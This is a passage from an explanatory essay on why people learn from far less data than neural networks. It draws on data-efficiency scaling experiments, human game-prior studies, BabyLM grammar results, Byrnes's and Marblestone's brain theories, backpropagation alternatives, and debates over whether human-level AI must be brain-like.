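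Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, ran a more direct test, with 200 million tokens of web text, the amount Patel gives for a person. They let the networks reread the text and put no limit on computation. With the usual settings, a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, because it fitted accidents of the training text. A much stronger penalty on large weights, up to 30 times the usual one, solved this. The loss then followed

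L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters, it is already within 0.04 of its limit, so making this network as big as a brain would gain almost nothing.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped more. Three networks of 300 million parameters each, averaged this way, did better than the projected limit for a single network of any size. Kim and colleagues estimate that their best combination of methods, taken to its limit, would match the standard recipe with 5.17 times less data. Better training can evidently get more out of a limited amount of text, and AI developers had little reason to look for such methods while new text was plentiful.

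None of this shows that brain size is unimportant. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to, and the formula describes transformers trained in a particular way on text. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that brains belong to a different regime, in which a hugely oversized network learns in very large steps from a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve, which seems right if the formula is even roughly correct. But the curve could differ because of a prior, a learning rule or the kind of data.

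### A game without familiar cues

Samuel Knoche, who writes about AI, thinks the gap in learning speed between people and neural networks is mostly illusory. He describes a teenager's thirty hours of driving lessons as fine-tuning after nearly two decades of pre-training. On this view, comparing the teenager with a network that starts from random weights is unfair, because the teenager already knows about roads, pedestrians and the laws of motion.

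The best experimental support comes from Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a hostile pink creature. They redrew it to hide the cues that people normally rely on, without changing the layout or the shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

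| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures disguise the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects look like something misleading | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
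| Objects, meanings, usable surfaces and similarities all hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the hardest version, people explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The true average may be longer than 20 minutes, since many gave up before finishing. Misleading objects slowed people more than meaningless ones did, which fits the idea that a wrong prior can be worse than none. In another small game, players headed straight for a princess and missed hidden rewards, while a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

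Dubey and colleagues also tested a curiosity-driven learning program on a smaller game it could manage. Hiding what objects meant, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to the program, so the redrawn versions weren't simply harder to process. Hiding visual similarities nearly doubled the number of actions it needed, probably because its convolutional network is built to treat things that look alike in the same way.

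The experiment shows that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but suggests that it doesn't fully explain how quickly people learn. In a first test with a simple game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the program about 4 million, roughly 1,300 times as many. Redrawing that game raised the human figure to 6,500 and left the program's about the same, so the program still needed about 600 times as many actions. Hiding everything in the larger game slowed people by a factor of 11. If it had the same effect in the simple game, the program would still need about 120 times as many actions as a person. Part of that remaining gap also comes from prior knowledge, because people still knew things such as how arrow keys work and that games have goals.

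The experiment also doesn't separate what people inherit from what they learn. People have to learn that keys open doors, for example. The most useful cue was that distinct objects are worth investigating, and Dubey and colleagues note that infants have a primitive notion of objects by two months, well before they recognise particular kinds. This order is consistent with children inheriting a bias towards objects and learning the rest, but they could also have learned the notion of objects in those two months.

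Prior learning should help a trained model just as it helps an adult, but Patel objects that it helps the model much less. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. AI companies, however, pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, and models may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. Knoche replies that a trained model can often learn a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software after reading the manual once.

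A language model can learn quickly from an example in its prompt and still need far more data for training, because the quick learning leaves its weights unchanged. Training that changes the weights may need less data than current practice suggests, though. When Kim and colleagues gave an already trained model further training on mathematical text, their recipe did better with 4 billion tokens than the standard one did with 73 billion.

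### What blind and deafblind people can learn

Counting only words leaves out nearly everything a child perceives. Knoche estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, after allowing for the overlap between them. Over the 200 million seconds a child is awake by age 12, that comes to 2.4 × 10^15 bits. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about four bits of information each, holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits. By this measure, the child has had 15 times as much data as a model trained on that text.

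Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory data by adulthood. Knoche's estimate for vision alone is equivalent to 600 trillion tokens at the same four bits per token. The estimates differ by a factor of thousands because what reaches the eye changes little from one moment to the next, and there is no agreed way to discount the repetition.

Evidence from people born blind avoids the accounting problem. Byrnes estimates that more than 99 per cent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, and that vision and hearing together make up more than 99.5 per cent. Yet he argues that blind and deafblind people are about as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except at tasks that depend directly on the missing sense. Patel makes the same argument. Blind people are not slow to learn everything, as they would be if the volume of visual data were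 what made people quick learners.

This is strong evidence that general intelligence doesn't need visual data, but weaker evidence that it needs no sensory data beyond language. On Knoche's way of counting, removing 99.5 per cent of the sensory stream still leaves the equivalent of about 3 trillion tokens, mostly from touch and the body's own movements. Blind children also explore the world by hand, and may learn more per bit by choosing what to touch next than sighted children do by watching. The evidence from deafblind people is more limited than that from blind people, because few people are deafblind from birth, and many of those also have other medical conditions.

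Patel adds that deaf people who use only sign language and writing take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent. That may be true of some, but sign languages are full languages that convey ideas about as fast as speech, so a deaf child in a signing family may not lack exposure to language.

### Language models trained on a child's ration of words

Models can be compared with children much more closely on grammar, because researchers can train a model on roughly as many words as a child hears. Grammar is also relevant to Sutskever's argument, since language is older than mathematics and may have had time to shape the brain. Noam Chomsky has long argued that children hear too little evidence to work out grammar unless they are born with constraints specific to language.

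Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round that adds Dutch and Chinese to English. The standard tracks allow ten passes through the text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that these tracks set no limit on computation.

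The usual test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared results across the challenge and related experiments. The best score was 0.81 with 10 million words of training text and 0.86 with 100 million. Individual people score about 0.9, and the majority verdict of a group scores 0.96.

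Those are good scores for so little text. They suggest that frontier models don't need trillions of words for ordinary grammar, and that most of their training text goes towards facts and other skills. But ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of exposure, whereas Bazin and colleagues estimate that a child has heard about 50 million by age five, when its grammar is close to an adult's. Only about a tenth of the best model's training text was speech to children. A third came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model, so the best model could have indirectly learned some of what the larger one had learned from far more text. The best score for a model that only predicts the next word, as the models behind most chatbots do, was 0.75.

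The models do much worse on the constructions that Chomsky's argument relies on. To turn "the dog that can swim is asleep" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front, although "can" comes first. The rule depends on how the phrases nest, not on word order alone. Bazin and colleagues report that small models barely beat chance at forming questions, and that training on 50 million words instead of 10 million didn't help. On a separate test of how models generalise from ambiguous examples, most BabyLM entries followed surface patterns rather than grammatical ones.

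Children therefore seem to have a bias towards nested structure that these networks lack. It could be a prior specific to language, a general preference for hierarchy that also helps with planning and mathematics, or a result of learning what sentences are about. The type of training text hardly affects the networks' performance. Networks trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as networks trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text, though in another experiment a more child-like mixture did better. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the results neither refute Chomsky nor show that he is right.

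### Planning, and Byrnes's objection

A learner also needs less real experience if it can imagine some. Knoche points to EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of how a game works and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It did terribly at some games where rewards are rare and the player has to explore, scoring 100 on Private Eye against a person's 70,000. The human players could presumably use the kind of prior knowledge that Dubey and colleagues made useless in their experiment.

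Byrnes agrees that the brain plans with a learned model of the world, but doesn't think this eliminates the gap. A program that plays a hundred real games and millions of imagined ones has still practised millions of times. People replay memories too, but they mostly aren't attending to anything new while they do, so replay replaces new experience instead of adding to it.

Byrnes's stronger objection assumes that the machine has as much experience as the teenager. Suppose a known general-purpose learning algorithm spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then had thirty hours in a real car. He says no existing algorithm would then drive like a person. If one could, companies would surely have used it, since this would be far easier than what they have done.

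Knoche accepts that some algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for learning world models that transfer to new situations. He gives a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with a few ordinary improvements and about two years of varied driving, could drive as well as a person. That would be less total experience than a teenager has had, though nobody has tried it. He thinks such a network would be too big for a car's computer, which could explain why companies haven't done this. So Byrnes's thought experiment shows that prior experience only helps a learner that can carry it over to a new task, but not that the missing algorithm must be exotic.

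### How much of the gap remains

Larger models and better training could reduce the text needed by a factor of about 150. This figure combines a 7-fold saving from unlimited parameters, a 5-fold saving from Kim and colleagues' methods, and a 4-fold saving from rereading, since Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that rereading a text up to about four times works nearly as well as reading fresh text. The estimate is generous because the savings may overlap and no brain has unlimited parameters. Dividing Patel's ratio of 50,000 to a million by 150 would still leave a factor of roughly 300 to 7,000.

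Breadth of knowledge probably explains much of the gap between the amount of data models and people need, since models get close to human scores on ordinary grammar with 100 million words. Sensory experience must explain some of it, but blind people's abilities make it unlikely that the volume of visual data does. In the game experiment, familiar visual cues gave people about a tenfold advantage on one kind of task, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that advantage is inherited. No one yet knows how much of the remaining gap comes from a general evolved prior and how much from a better learning algorithm. The clearest signs of this remaining gap are that children pick up nested grammar and that people can turn a little practice into a lasting new skill.

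## Whether the important inheritance is rewards or learning rules

Evolution may have helped people learn both algebra and faces by giving them rewards or a learning procedure, rather than knowledge about the world. The rewards, such as the satisfaction of curiosity or the approval of others, would guide what people learn. The learning procedure would let them learn more from each experience. Sutskever's objection about recent skills rules out neither, since both could also help with new subjects, as when curiosity leads a child to learn about numbers.

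### What "learning from scratch" allows

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a post he revised in January 2026, Byrnes proposes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. He calls this part the learning subsystem. The cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions, make up about 80 per cent of the brain, and the cerebellum adds about 10 per cent. Most of the rest is the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the steering subsystem. It supplies inborn reflexes and the rewards that guide learning.

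Byrnes uses "from scratch" to describe a part of the brain whose first outputs help the animal no more often than chance would, and improve only through learning within the animal's life. An artificial network with random weights starts in the same condition, as does an empty flash drive.

Byrnes's definition still lets the genome set the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and hyperparameters such as how fast and at what age each area learns. He says even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would fit. An untrained convolutional network also fits, despite its strong inductive bias. The definition rules out inherited weights that already perform a task, like those Shuvaev and colleagues' g-networks generated.

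The learning can also start before birth. If V1 gets its edge filters by applying a Hebbian rule to retinal waves, it still learns from scratch by Byrnes's definition. The definition is therefore compatible with most of what researchers have found in newborn visual cortex, but this makes his hypothesis hard to test, because he can attribute almost any early cortical ability to learning in the womb.

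Byrnes's hypothesis changes what Zador's animal examples show. If colts walk and deer mice dig because of circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus, those skills aren't evidence of inborn knowledge in the cortex. Byrnes complains that Zador never considers that the cortex and brainstem might differ in this way.

Newborn behaviour gives his view some support. He cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gradually takes over during the first year and beyond. Babies born with almost no cortex can often suck, cry and move much as other newborns do. Such cases show that the lower brain can produce these behaviours without the cortex, but a healthy newborn's cortex might still contribute to them.

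Byrnes's most distinctive evidence comes from the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells. These tiny cells mix incoming signals in many combinations, and later cells can learn which combinations are useful. He thinks chance decides which of the nearby signals each granule cell receives. Suppose each cell takes four inputs and selects each one from 32 nearby fibres. Each selection takes 5 bits to specify, so the full list would need

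50 × 10^9 × 4 × 5 = 10^12 bits

That is about 170 times the genome's capacity. A short rule could in principle determine the wiring without listing every connection, but genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of cells that seem to do the same job. If the mixtures are random, later cells can't use them without learning. The argument works better for the cerebellum than for the neocortex, where only some areas have granule cells of this kind.

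Byrnes says he is confident mainly because he has assumed the hypothesis for years and kept finding satisfying explanations of other facts. That should persuade others much less than it persuades him. He also acknowledges that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would probably reject it.

### Whether all cortex runs the same algorithm

Cortical uniformity is the idea that every part of the cortex uses roughly the same algorithm, so vision, language and planning differ mostly because of what each area learns. If true, it would make Byrnes's hypothesis much more likely. The reverse doesn't hold, since different areas could use different algorithms and still all learn from scratch.

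Transplants, like the rewired ferrets, are a reason to believe in uniformity. In 1991 Schlaggar and O'Leary moved embryonic visual cortex into the part of newborn rats' brains that handles touch from the whiskers. The transplanted tissue developed the barrel-shaped clusters of cells that normally form there, one for each whisker, so evidently its origin didn't commit it to vision.

Byrnes also notes that the six-layered neocortex changes gradually into older cortex with three layers, which looks to him like variation in one algorithm. An engineer can shrink some layers of a neural network until they vanish, and the network can still learn throughout. But nobody could gradually turn a sorting program into one that solves logic puzzles and have something useful at every stage.

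Differences between cortical areas are evidence against a uniform cortex. Areas differ in the thickness of their layers, the shapes of their cells and their long-distance connections. One widely used map divides the human cortex into 180 areas in each hemisphere. In 2014 Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued in *Science* that the cortex may use a varied set of elementary computations instead of one repeated circuit.

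Byrnes treats such differences as settings of a common algorithm. In an earlier post, *My computational framework for the brain*, he adds that different areas learn to predict different signals and receive different dopamine signals, or none. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that helps control learning from reward. With so many adjustable settings, a common algorithm is compatible with large differences between areas. Byrnes also makes a more definite claim, that anyone who understood how one area works would be well on the way to understanding the others. That seems plausible for neighbouring sensory areas, but we can't yet tell from the anatomy whether it holds for all areas.

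### How a crude detector can train a better one

If the cortex learns from scratch, it is hard to explain how desires could be inherited. People feel shame when they make a mistake in front of someone they admire, but no gene can specify which cortical neurons will represent that person. Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist who runs Convergent Research, discussed this problem with Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025). He thinks Byrnes has found the outline of an answer.

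The steering subsystem does its own sensory processing. The superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem, responds to crude patterns without help from visual cortex. In mice, for instance, an expanding dark shape overhead triggers an inborn escape response. Byrnes explains in *Two subsystems*, the next post in his series, that such a response needs an inborn detector because nothing guarantees which cortical neurons, if any, will learn the pattern.

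Marblestone uses spiders to explain how a crude detector could support a much more general fear:

1. Something small and dark scuttles towards a child. The superior colliculus detects it, and the child flinches.
2. At the same moment, neurons in the child's cortex that have learned to represent spiders are active. So are neurons that represent the kitchen, where this happens.
3. A predictor, perhaps in the amygdala, receives signals from these neurons and tries to predict flinches just before they occur.
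4. Whenever the prediction is wrong, the connections from the active neurons change to reduce the error.
5. Later, somebody tells the child, "There's a spider on your back." The words activate the spider neurons, and the predictor responds although the superior colliculus has detected nothing.

A simple learning rule is enough for the fourth step. Let the prediction be the sum of the connection strengths from the active neurons, and let the outcome be 1 for a flinch and 0 for none. After each event, every active connection changes by

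0.5 × (outcome − prediction)

The spider and kitchen connections both start at 0. A spider in the kitchen makes the child flinch, so both rise to 0.5. On the next visit to the kitchen, the prediction is 0.5 but nothing happens, so the outcome is 0 and the kitchen connection falls to 0.25. A spider in the garden then raises the spider connection to 0.75. When the child hears the word "spider" in the bedroom, the predictor outputs 0.75, even though the superior colliculus has never responded to a word.

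The same rule would soon undo this learning. If no spider appeared, the connection would fall to 0.375, and a few conversations about spiders would nearly eliminate the fear. Elsewhere in his series, Byrnes solves this by having the steering subsystem treat the prediction as correct unless there is good evidence against it. The error is then zero, so the fear persists.

Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk magazine describes Byrnes's proposal that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them, for things like laughing, crying and tasting salt. The predictor generalises because its inputs from the cortex already do. The cortex must already have learned that the word, the picture and the animal belong together, and an inborn flinch doesn't explain how it learned that. So this mechanism explains how people come to care about new concepts better than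 it explains how they form those concepts so quickly.

An inborn signal can sometimes also help to form a concept. Marblestone describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with a detector for one thing setting another in motion. In a video of people handling objects, a hand usually does the moving, so the detector labels examples of hands for the model to learn from. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so once a face detector has located the eyes, the model can use the hand's position to learn which way a person is looking. The model learns both concepts without human labels, but babies may learn them differently.

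Animal experiments support some other parts of the theory. Young songbirds learn by comparing their own singing with a remembered song, and some of their dopamine neurons respond when a note is closer to or further from that song than expected. This error signal weakens when the bird is singing to a potential mate rather than practising. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. So brains have specialised training signals, some of which depend on what the animal has learned. Marblestone admits that Byrnes's theory is "far from validated in its details".

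### How much of the learning gap rewards could explain

Marblestone suspects that AI researchers have neglected the objectives that guide the brain's learning. Language models begin with a single objective, but he thinks evolution gave the brain many, which apply to different areas and switch on at different ages, so that a child effectively follows a curriculum.

This would suit a small genome. Patel remarked that a reward function can take one line of computer code, so a thousand of them would take up little space. At 50 characters a line, that is 400,000 bits, or 4 per cent of Worden's upper limit for the design of an animal brain. But a line that rewards eye contact also needs something to detect eyes. When Patel pressed him on this, Marblestone agreed that the steering subsystem must be complicated, but he could not estimate how much of the genome it needs.

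Marblestone's best biological evidence is a 2023 atlas of cell types in the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues. A disproportionate number of the types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He argues that inborn circuits need many cell types, because each type carries molecules that determine which other cells it connects to, whereas a learning network can be built from many copies of a few types. The finding fits his theory, but these regions also control hormones, breathing and body temperature, so a count of cell types can't show how many of them generate training signals.

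Good objectives could save data by leading a learner to the most informative examples. In the car-recognition example, the learner with 2^100 candidate rules would need about 7,230 random labelled pictures to get its error rate below a hundredth. If it could instead choose each picture so that the label eliminated half the remaining rules, it would find the exact rule after 100 pictures. Such pictures rarely exist, and a toddler doesn't calculate which examples would be most informative, but a child who loses interest in what it already understands may get part of the benefit.

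Language models are evidence against the view that rewards are the more important inheritance. Marblestone concedes that they learned language without an infant's social drives. They needed far more language data than an infant does, but we can't tell from the size of that gap whether different objectives would close it. A fairer test would change the objective while keeping the network and its data the same.

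In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes says the brain runs a "yet-to-be-invented variation" on model-based reinforcement learning, the approach that EfficientZero V2 uses in Atari games. He is therefore predicting a missing algorithm within a known family, and doesn't attribute the gap mainly to rewards. He told Liron Shapira, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), that language models get their power mainly from imitating human writing, whereas brains get theirs from reinforcement learning and planning. He also admitted that he was somewhat surprised by how much language models can do.

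According to Byrnes, general intelligence needs only a few inborn drives. He thinks curiosity is probably essential early on, perhaps with an interest in people and speech, because a learner driven only by curiosity might spend forever studying the shapes of clouds. An experienced learner could manage without inborn curiosity once it had discovered that seeking information is useful. Most human drives, such as guilt and the fear of spiders, seem unnecessary. Byrnes points to people who lack some of the usual social instincts but understand the world perfectly well. In his view, the full set of human rewards matters mainly to anyone who wants a machine to care about people.

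He also notes that the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87 per cent of the human brain, 79 per cent of a chimpanzee's, 51 per cent of a chicken's and 22 per cent of a frog's. The trend suggests that flexible intelligence needs a lot of learning tissue, but it doesn't show what algorithm that tissue runs.

### Backpropagation and its substitutes

The difficulty with backpropagation in a brain is already visible in a network with one input and two connections in a row, of strengths w₁ and w₂. Its output is w₂ × w₁ × input. If e is the output minus the target, and η is a small number that sets the learning speed, backpropagation changes the connections by

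change in w₂ = −η × e × w₁ × input

change in w₁ = −η × e × w₂ × input

The first line uses only the error and the signal that reaches the second connection. The second line includes w₂ because w₁ affects the output through w₂. With more layers, each correction depends on all the later connections.

A computer can look up w₂ in its memory. In a brain, the first synapse would have to receive the exact strength of another synapse further along, but nerve fibres carry signals mainly in one direction. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. Backpropagation also needs separate forward and backward passes, and errors that can be positive or negative, whereas a neuron's firing rate can't go below zero. Byrnes thinks evolution may have largely avoided the problem, since neurons can easily learn from errors in a single layer, and randomly mixing the inputs can do some of what a second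 layer would do.

In 2016 Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn without weight transport. Their method, feedback alignment, replaces w₂ in the second equation with a fixed random number. Suppose the input and the target are both 1, w₁ starts at 0, w₂ starts at −0.5, and the random number is 1. Backpropagation would first make w₁ negative, but feedback alignment makes it positive, which initially moves the output further from the target. Once w₁ is positive, the ordinary correction to w₂ increases w₂ too. With η at 0.5, w₂ has adapted to the random feedback by becoming positive after three updates, and the output has reached 0.85.

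Feedback alignment worked about as well as backpropagation on handwritten digits but did not scale well. In 2018, Bartunov and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, using networks with local connections and no weight sharing, as in the brain. It got about 7 per cent of pictures right on the first guess, against about 29 per cent for backpropagation in the same kind of network. A year later, Akrout and colleagues let the feedback connections learn to match the forward ones, without copying them, and nearly equalled backpropagation on ImageNet. So weight transport may not be a serious obstacle if the brain's feedback connections can learn in a similar way.

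In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and separate units represent the difference between the predicted and actual activity. The network first adjusts its activity to reduce the total error, and then each connection changes according to the activity and error at its two ends. Under some conditions, these local changes come close to those of backpropagation.

For years predictive coding worked only in fairly shallow networks. Pinchetti and colleagues found in 2024 that it matched backpropagation in small convolutional networks but fell behind as they made the networks deeper. In 2025 Innocenti and colleagues used it to train networks of up to 128 layers, though only on simple tasks such as recognising digits. That solves part of the depth problem but is still a long way from training a leading language model. Good results on images also don't show that the brain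 uses any of these methods. Marblestone thinks the brain may run poor versions of backpropagation through a few layers, or do something else entirely.

### Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton helped to popularise backpropagation in the 1980s and spent much of his career looking for the brain's equivalent. In 2020 he was still arguing, in a review written with Lillicrap and others, that feedback connections in the cortex might approximate backpropagation. In 2022 he proposed an alternative, the forward-forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on false data.

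In May 2023, as he left Google, Geoffrey Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* that backpropagation might be better than whatever the brain does. He had long assumed that making artificial networks more like brains would improve them. He changed his mind because GPT-4 seemed to hold hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, with perhaps a trillion connections to the brain's 100 trillion. He also stressed that identical digital copies of a network can learn from different data and then pool their weight changes. This advantage comes from digital hardware and does not depend on the learning rule.

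Hinton has since repeated the argument in lectures, and has described brains and language models as solving different problems. A language model has far fewer connections than a brain but learns from far more experience. He remains interested in biological learning, and said in his December 2024 Nobel lecture that he was still optimistic that the brain would turn out to use sleep for unlearning, an idea from his 1980s work on networks called Boltzmann machines.

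Hinton's comparison and Patel's are compatible, because language models hold more knowledge per connection while people learn more per word they hear or read. A learning rule that packs many facts into a limited number of connections need not be the best at learning from a few examples. GPT-4's knowledge also doesn't prove that its rule is better at packing, since no person has read nearly as much. But Hinton's argument weakens the assumption that the brain's rule must be superior because people need less data.

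### Experiments that could test these ideas

The best test of learning from scratch would prevent a mammal's cortex from learning during development and then switch it on. Byrnes's hypothesis predicts that the cortex would contribute nothing useful at first. Barabási and colleagues reported a similar experiment on zebrafish in 2024. They raised larvae in an anaesthetic that blocked nerve impulses, then washed it out. The fish could swim, and 75 to 90 per cent of the time they turned correctly to follow moving stripes. These circuits are mostly in what Byrnes would call the steering subsystem, so the result fits his scheme. But it also shows that complex visual wiring can develop without practice. A similar result in mammalian cortex would be strong evidence against his hypothesis.

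Researchers could test cortical uniformity by measuring how synapses in several cortical areas change under the same pattern of activity. The results would be consistent with uniformity if the areas used different settings of one learning rule, but finding rules that no common form could describe would count strongly against it.

If inborn detectors train the cortex, damaging one early should impair the learning that depends on it, even if the cortex is healthy. Infant monkeys without a working superior colliculus should look less at faces, and should develop weaker face patches unless something else draws their attention to faces. Marblestone also wants wiring maps of several mammals with different social instincts. On his theory, their inborn wiring should differ most in the steering subsystem. Engineers could also add inborn objectives like these to an artificial learner and measure how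 much data they save, if any.

A learning rule close to backpropagation should send different corrections to different neurons, depending on how each affects the result, unlike a single reward signal broadcast to the whole area. Francioni and colleagues tested this in mice whose brain activity controlled a moving pattern on a screen. One group of neurons moved the pattern towards the target when active, and another moved it away. In a 2023 preprint, they reported that the outer branches of the two groups received different signals, as a neuron-specific rule would require. Several alternatives to backpropagation also predict this result. Timing is one way to tell them apart. In predictive coding, neurons should first shift towards the activity that would have given the right answer, and their synapses should change afterwards, whereas in backpropagation the synapses change first.

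## The argument that only a brain-like machine can match human abilities

Someone can argue that human-level AI must be brain-like without knowing which learning rule the brain uses. Zador does so by looking at the goal. He concludes his 2019 paper by saying that what people call artificial general intelligence "is not general at all". It has to match human capacities so tightly, he thinks, that only a machine structured like a brain can achieve it. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

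1. What people call general intelligence is the particular set of things that humans can do.
2. A machine counts as generally intelligent only if it matches that set.
3. Matching the set closely leaves very little freedom in how to build the machine.
4. So the machine must have a structure similar to a brain's.

Human intelligence does seem specialised. People recognise a friend's walk at a distance but struggle to multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. The third premise is the weak point, because two machines could behave alike and have quite different wiring. Zador himself notes that a network with enough adjustable parameters can fit any function, and that in theory a fully connected network of three layers is enough.

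Such a network might need an impossible number of units or training examples. A more defensible version of the premise is that only brain-like designs can learn the human set of abilities with feasible amounts of data and computation. This is a claim about which routes are practical, so evidence can count for or against it.

Training data can also give a machine human-like abilities without brain-like wiring. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it learns to do many of the things they do in writing. Similarly, Gokce and Schrimpf's image networks made more primate-like errors as training increased, although their match to primate neurons levelled off.

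The argument also depends on how many human abilities the machine has to match. Matching all of them would include catching a ball, following a conversation in a noisy room and perhaps enjoying a joke. Most paid work requires far fewer. Human-level AI falls somewhere in between, because it has to cover nearly all cognitive work. It has to learn an unfamiliar job and remember what it learned, but it doesn't have to catch a ball.

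### Birds and aeroplanes

Zador expects the objection that aeroplanes fly without being much like birds. He agrees that a plane flies faster, higher and further than a bird and carries vastly more, but says no plane can dive for a fish or swoop silently onto a mouse. Similarly, he says, computers beat people at chess but can't match them across the particular range of tasks that counts as general intelligence.

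The comparison between birds and planes shows that a different design usually brings different abilities, but a plane's inability to catch fish doesn't matter to passengers crossing the Atlantic. Engineers have also reproduced more of what birds do by building other machines. Helicopters hover and gliders soar quietly, and neither has feathers. Building one machine that did everything a bird does would be much harder, but an AI system can consist of several programs working together.

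It is also unclear how different a plane is from a bird. The forum post *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* points out that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, and that a plane, unlike a blimp, flies using wings. Zador asks for "the same design principles" in his final sentence. If a fixed metal wing follows the same principle as a flapping feathered one, then a large artificial network may already follow the same principles as a brain, since it too consists of many simple units that learn by changing their connections. His conclusion might then be true, but it would give engineers little reason to change what they are doing.

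Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, uses the same comparison in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* to argue more broadly that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain would be enough, evolution would still have produced the brain we have. A brain ten times larger would use far more energy and make birth even more dangerous, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances. Natural selection would therefore favour shortcuts that an engineer with a large computer might not need. Kokotajlo adds that much of the brain's complexity may serve to make animals pursue survival and reproduction, rather than to make them capable.

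A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence is if he is right. Suppose you think it equally likely that human-level AI needs an intricate design and that it doesn't. You would expect to find an intricate brain with a probability of 99 per cent in the first case and, for Kokotajlo's reasons, 95 per cent in the second. Seeing that the brain is intricate should then raise your estimate that AI needs intricacy from 50 per cent to

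0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 51 per cent

He also compared the power-to-weight ratio of engines with that of bird muscle. Engines improved steadily, and powered flight arrived at about the time they caught up. Kokotajlo infers that engine power determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, while insight and experiment determined who invented it. He admits that this is weak evidence because it is a single case.

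Kokotajlo's reply doesn't quite answer Zador's argument, because he has in mind "transformative" AI, which could change the world while remaining worse than people at some things, whereas Zador wants a machine that does what we do. Both could be right. But Kokotajlo offers a useful standard. Anyone who points to a special feature of the brain has to show that AI needs it and that engineers won't soon find it once they have enough computing power. To prove that a brain-like design is strictly necessary, they would also have to show that only a brain-like structure can provide the feature. Learning from little data is the best candidate, but the case for it is still incomplete because nobody knows what makes people so good at it.

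### The bitter lesson and its critics

The best-known case against building in structure is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says the lesson of 70 years of AI research is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the ...". In fields such as chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, he writes, researchers built in what they knew about the problem, which helped for a while. Then, as computers became cheaper, programs that relied more on search or learning overtook theirs. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds, such as our ways of thinking about space and objects, are too complex to build in by hand, and that researchers should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover them.

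Sutton's lesson is a generalisation from history, and convolution is at least a partial exception, since it has stayed competitive despite being built in. The lesson also leaves room for a lot of brain-inspired work. A learning rule copied from the cortex or a drive like curiosity would be a meta-method in Sutton's sense. His argument counts against building in the concept of an object, but much less against studying how a child acquires it.

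François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, gives priors a larger role. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns its priors and experience into skill at new tasks. He argues that a person and a machine can only be compared fairly if they start with similar priors. For his puzzles, he chose priors that developmental psychologists find in infants, such as notions of objects, goals, number and simple geometry.

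In a 2018 paper, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further and proposed that AI needs more innate machinery, including ways to represent objects, places and causes, and to apply a rule to any item of a given type. He pointed out that the Go program AlphaGo Zero, despite its reputation for starting from nothing, had the rules of the game and tree search built in.

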